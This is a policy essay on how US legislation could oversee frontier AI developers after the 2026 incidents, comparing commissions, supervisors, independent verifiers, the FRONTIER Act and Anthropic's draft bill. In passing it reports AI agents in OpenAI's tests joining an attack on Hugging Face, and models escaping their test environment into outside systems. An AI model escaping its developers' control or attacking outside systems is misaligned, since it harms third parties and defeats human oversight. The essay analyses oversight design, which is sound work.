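The break-ins of summer 2026 made the oversight of frontier developers urgent in Washington, and by December Congress had several rival bills. Anyone designing such oversight has to decide who gathers the facts, who pays those people, who judges what the facts mean, and what the statute fixes in advance. Woodrow Wilson and Theodore Roosevelt had argued about similar choices in 1912. The main new idea in 2026 was the independent verifier, an outside organisation that a developer hires to check its models or its compliance. Several bills relied on them instead of government inspectors.

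### A commission under presidential control

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposed the body most like the old railroad commissions. He is a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations. He wants the commission to have a chair and perhaps five members, because a group deliberates more than a single leader and brings in more points of view. It would investigate companies, require regular reports, impose penalties and issue emergency orders, and courts could review most of its decisions. Congress would set its powers and leave it to write the rules. Sunstein is unsure whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license models. He suggests that it might report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, a short deadline because it would still be hiring staff.

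Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency with a wider remit. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data, because AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and other markets that Congress has never properly regulated. They argue that the state laws, the White House's actions and a draft bill from Anthropic all rely on a public body with deep technical and legal skills, and that no such body exists. A wide remit would help the agency's specialists understand the whole industry. It would also give them more work, and privacy might take up time they need for frontier safety.

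Either body would probably come under political control. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Sunstein thinks there may be other exceptions but doubts that Congress could make an AI commission independent. A president who disliked a finding could replace the people who made it. CAISI, which never had legal independence, lost its new head after four days in April.

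As a partial remedy, Sunstein suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it might have a political cost. Even without independence, a commission would have some advantages, since it would have to give reasons for its rules and defend them in court. The administration, by contrast, lifted its June restriction on Anthropic's models after private negotiations. People who think elected leaders should make such important decisions may not see presidential control as a drawback.

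### Self-regulation on the model of accountants and brokers

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that no independent party checks whether developers follow their own safety processes. He proposes that an independent body write a standard for frontier developers and that a corps of auditors verify that each developer meets it. Both would sit outside the government to avoid the president's control.

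His model is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write standards, and for about 25 years it worked like a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the members of its standard-setting board became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

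This is a good example of a private body becoming independent of its industry, but the change took 28 years and required pressure from a government agency that could refuse to accept the body's work. Accountants can check a company's books against invoices and bank balances, whereas an AI auditor has no comparable record of whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. Companies also still choose and pay their own accounting auditors, so an independent standard-setter does not remove the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment measured.

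In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different way to fund AI oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. FINRA examines brokers, punishes them for breaking the rules, and uses software to search reports of every trade for signs of manipulation. A similar body for AI could pay its staff more than the government does. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

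Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law and because the SEC oversees it and approves its work. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this backing. FINRA also oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm pays for much of it. An AI body might depend on about five large companies for funding, and each could threaten to leave if membership were voluntary.

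### Supervisors assigned to one company

Peter Wills argued in a 2025 paper that governments should supervise frontier developers continuously, as they do nuclear plants and the largest banks. Supervisors can demand any relevant information and choose how to respond. Wills suggests they should be able to delay a model's release, order changes to the model or undo its release.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases resident inspectors at the power plants they oversee, because the dangers come from physical equipment. Bank supervisors can do more of their work from a distance. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in total. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures, and supervisors regularly meet bank staff, from directors to specialists. They mainly assess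 whether the bank manages its risks well. They sometimes examine a particular subject in more depth, and check the underlying data if an answer seems doubtful.

On the same scale, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, roughly the number of technical staff at Britain's AISI. Fees from the companies could pay for them. The supervisors might receive test results, records of the models' written reasoning and alerts from a company's own monitoring tools. A supervisor with this access could have questioned OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. But OpenAI's staff had seen the same alert, so access would have helped only if the supervisor had understood it better or been more cautious.

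The strongest objection to supervision is capture through daily contact, which Landis had described in 1960. Supervisors also usually keep what companies tell them confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the supervisors are too lenient. Wills recommends moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, barring them for several years from working for a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work. He also suggests that they examine the same practice at several companies at once, which makes it easier to notice when one is doing worse. Rotation would take supervisors away from companies they had spent years learning about, but with so few developers, their knowledge would at least stay in the same office.

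Banks and nuclear plants also have agreed measures of risk. A nuclear engineer can estimate the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core, and a bank can estimate how much it might lose on a bad day. Frontier AI has no such measure. Defenders of supervision take this as a reason to rely on officials' judgement, since nobody knows enough to write good rules, but the lack of a measure also makes that judgement hard to check.

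### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give much of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties increase with their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

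- Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed independent verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this group contains roughly five companies.

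A laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would still not need a framework or an audit, because those requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test. But it could be fined for failing to report an incident, which the main penalty clauses in California and New York do not allow. The definition of an incident is also broader than in the state laws, and includes the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt.

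The bill leaves much of its content to regulations. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would then review them every year. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer can comply by writing a vague framework and following it. The Under Secretary would need to know enough to say what a good framework contains, but could compare the ones companies have already published.

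The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, while the independent verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. To get a licence, a verifier must explain its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must assess the developer at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer must provide unredacted records, and officials can read the full report and the evidence behind it. They can also order another assessment to check a finding, which resembles the surprise measurements in Gujarat.

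The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who might not require random assignment or payment from a common fund. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately safe, which is a good reason to be careful. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone learned its work was poor. It would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

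The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent, but nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 20 per cent one. Requiring the developer to hand over all its records would not solve this, because the developer doesn't know the probability either.

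The bill also contains an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
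3. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days. These requirements are the bill's main protection against political misuse, since the president can dismiss both the Secretary and the Under Secretary. The bill would also forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration cited national security for its June restriction on Anthropic, so it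 might have been able to argue that this clause did not apply.

### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. According to CNA's summary of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and have independent verifiers evaluate them periodically. The verifiers would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

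The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

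Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose comments appear in the newsletter thezvi, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. The draft grants almost no power to write regulations and makes a suspension harder to obtain. He thought it was better in that verifiers would work for a developer continuously and have stronger rights to information.

| Design | Who gathers the facts | Who pays them | Who judges | What the statute fixes |
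|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The commission, partly from company reports | Taxpayers or AI companies | The commissioners, with court review | The commission's powers |
| Bank-style supervision | Officials assigned to one company | Usually the companies, through fees | The same officials | Rights of access and broad aims |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Licensed verifiers | The developer | The verifier, and the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Size of developer, level of harm, deadlines |
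| Anthropic's draft | Registered verifiers | The developer | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Level of harm, sources of danger, deadlines |

### Proving an imminent risk before any harm

An emergency power is meant to prevent a disaster, so officials would have to apply a limit of 50 casualties or $1 billion to a prediction of the harm. That makes the limit less of a fixed rule than it looks, though it would be fairly easy to apply after a disaster.

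If the Commerce Department had asked a judge on 10 July 2026, the day before the attack on Hugging Face, to stop OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, its best evidence would have been the earlier warning signs, all of which were in OpenAI's own records. Even with the full records, the department could not have shown that the agents were about to cause $1 billion in damage. The attack does not seem to have come close to either limit, so the power would probably not have applied even if everyone had known the attack was coming.

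A power meant for catastrophes doesn't need to cover every break-in, but a much worse attack might look the same at first.

For a biological weapon, officials would need to show that the model could give real help and that somebody was about to use it. The developer would hold most of the test results, although AISI or CAISI might have some of its own. Evidence about a user could come from the developer's conversation records or from intelligence agencies, so the government might know something the company did not. A specialist would also have to compare the model's answers with the published science, because the FRONTIER Act counts only assistance that is not publicly available.

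A model's escape from its developer's control would be the hardest to prove in advance. The developer holds the evidence, which would be the model's written reasoning and its behaviour in tests, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. If a judge asked for proof that an escape was imminent, an honest expert would often have to say that nobody knew whether it was.

The rule also sets no minimum probability of harm. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and Anthropic's draft reportedly requires a foreseeable and imminent one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that halting a model for 45 days costs $5 billion and prevents a possible catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 per cent. A judge who wanted proof that the catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse a halt even at 40 per cent, when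 the expected loss was $40 billion. A court's standard of proof may therefore matter more than the casualty figure in the statute.

Speed also matters, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted about as long as the 72 hours a verifier would be given to report a danger it had already identified. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before holding a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they know less about AI than the officials asking for the order. In 1973 Chief Judge Bazelon admitted that he could not assess the engineering calculations in the carmakers' case.

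### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Many AI safety advocates disliked the draft. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted in the newsletter, said that the head of the responsible agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would give this explanation no special weight. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm from leaving the model running. Nate Soares thought the draft would make a dangerous model even harder to stop.

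Bullock objected mainly that the verifiers would not need a licence. Developers could then choose whichever verifier charged the least and caused the least trouble, and verifiers would compete on those terms. The factories in Gujarat chose their auditors this way. The rule that payment must not depend on the result would not prevent this, because a verifier can expect to lose its next contract if its report is too harsh.

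The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin argued that it might stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. This was a practical concern because eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act, noted that Anthropic's June framework had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's proposals, and he thought the draft was weaker.

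Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody ever could. The limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He also defended some changes made after the summer's incidents, which would let a court stop a company from using a model internally and require developers to report when a model broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems. He promised to rewrite the draft so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for verifiers. Anthropic was still considering how to prevent developers from seeking out lenient verifiers.

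Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement. But he objected to Cimino's comparison with emergency orders for unsafe workplaces, because a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue later. He also pointed out that a verifier chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

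Cimino said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. Politico had reported that the draft would expressly forbid any other agency to suspend a model. Both may be true if the ban covers only suspensions for the kinds of danger the bill lists, but whether the ban is that narrow would matter a great deal to a company the president disliked.

Anthropic had reason to fear political abuse of an emergency power. The administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit such a power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Requiring a judge's order protects a company from abuse better than the FRONTIER Act's hearing, in which the Secretary reviews the Secretary's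 own decision, but it also makes a necessary halt slower and less certain. Anthropic's commercial interest and its fear of political abuse are both reasons to want this requirement, so the draft does not show which mattered more.

### Triggers that go out of date

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to it. Officials would have to review the threshold every two years, but could not lower it if they found it too high.

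Another bill was already out of date in this sense when its sponsors introduced it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down powerful AI systems. Representatives Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

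Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem in its assessments because it does not write any single test into the statute. Competing verifiers can improve their methods, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its methods become obsolete. This is a good reason to keep test details out of a statute. But officials must still be able to tell when a method has become obsolete, and competition will improve the tests only if developers choose verifiers for their rigour.

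Relying on verifiers would not create more experts, because the bill would draw on the same small group of people whom AISI, CAISI and the developers want to hire. Verifiers could pay higher salaries than the government and could subcontract specialised work, but the Under Secretary would still need some equally capable people to license and check them. The bill allows for a shortage of verifiers by not requiring the largest developers to hire one until a year after the first verifier with room for a client received its licence. Congress would also receive a yearly report on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

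### Voluntary promises

Developers had promised some outside checks without waiting for Congress. In September Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, they would not need a new invitation after each incident. But unless a contract or a law protects them, the company still chooses the evaluators and decides what they can see and how long they stay.

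Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has described the approach as self-policing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's new "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes it easy to see which companies have hired an auditor, but it does not settle what the auditors should test or whether officials will read their reports. Under a voluntary accord, the government also has little formal power over a company that hires a weak auditor.

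### The position in early December

In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a vote in December. The midterm elections changed the negotiations. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

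The original bill would have prevented states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. In November Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also planned to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by 4 December.

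Technology companies would prefer a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. One rulebook would certainly be simpler for companies, but states could not correct any mistakes in it.

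Two newer proposals would give officials more power than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verifiers for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improved. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary of Commerce's power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so officials might have to use it before they had the staff to inform the decision.

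Any of these bills would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.
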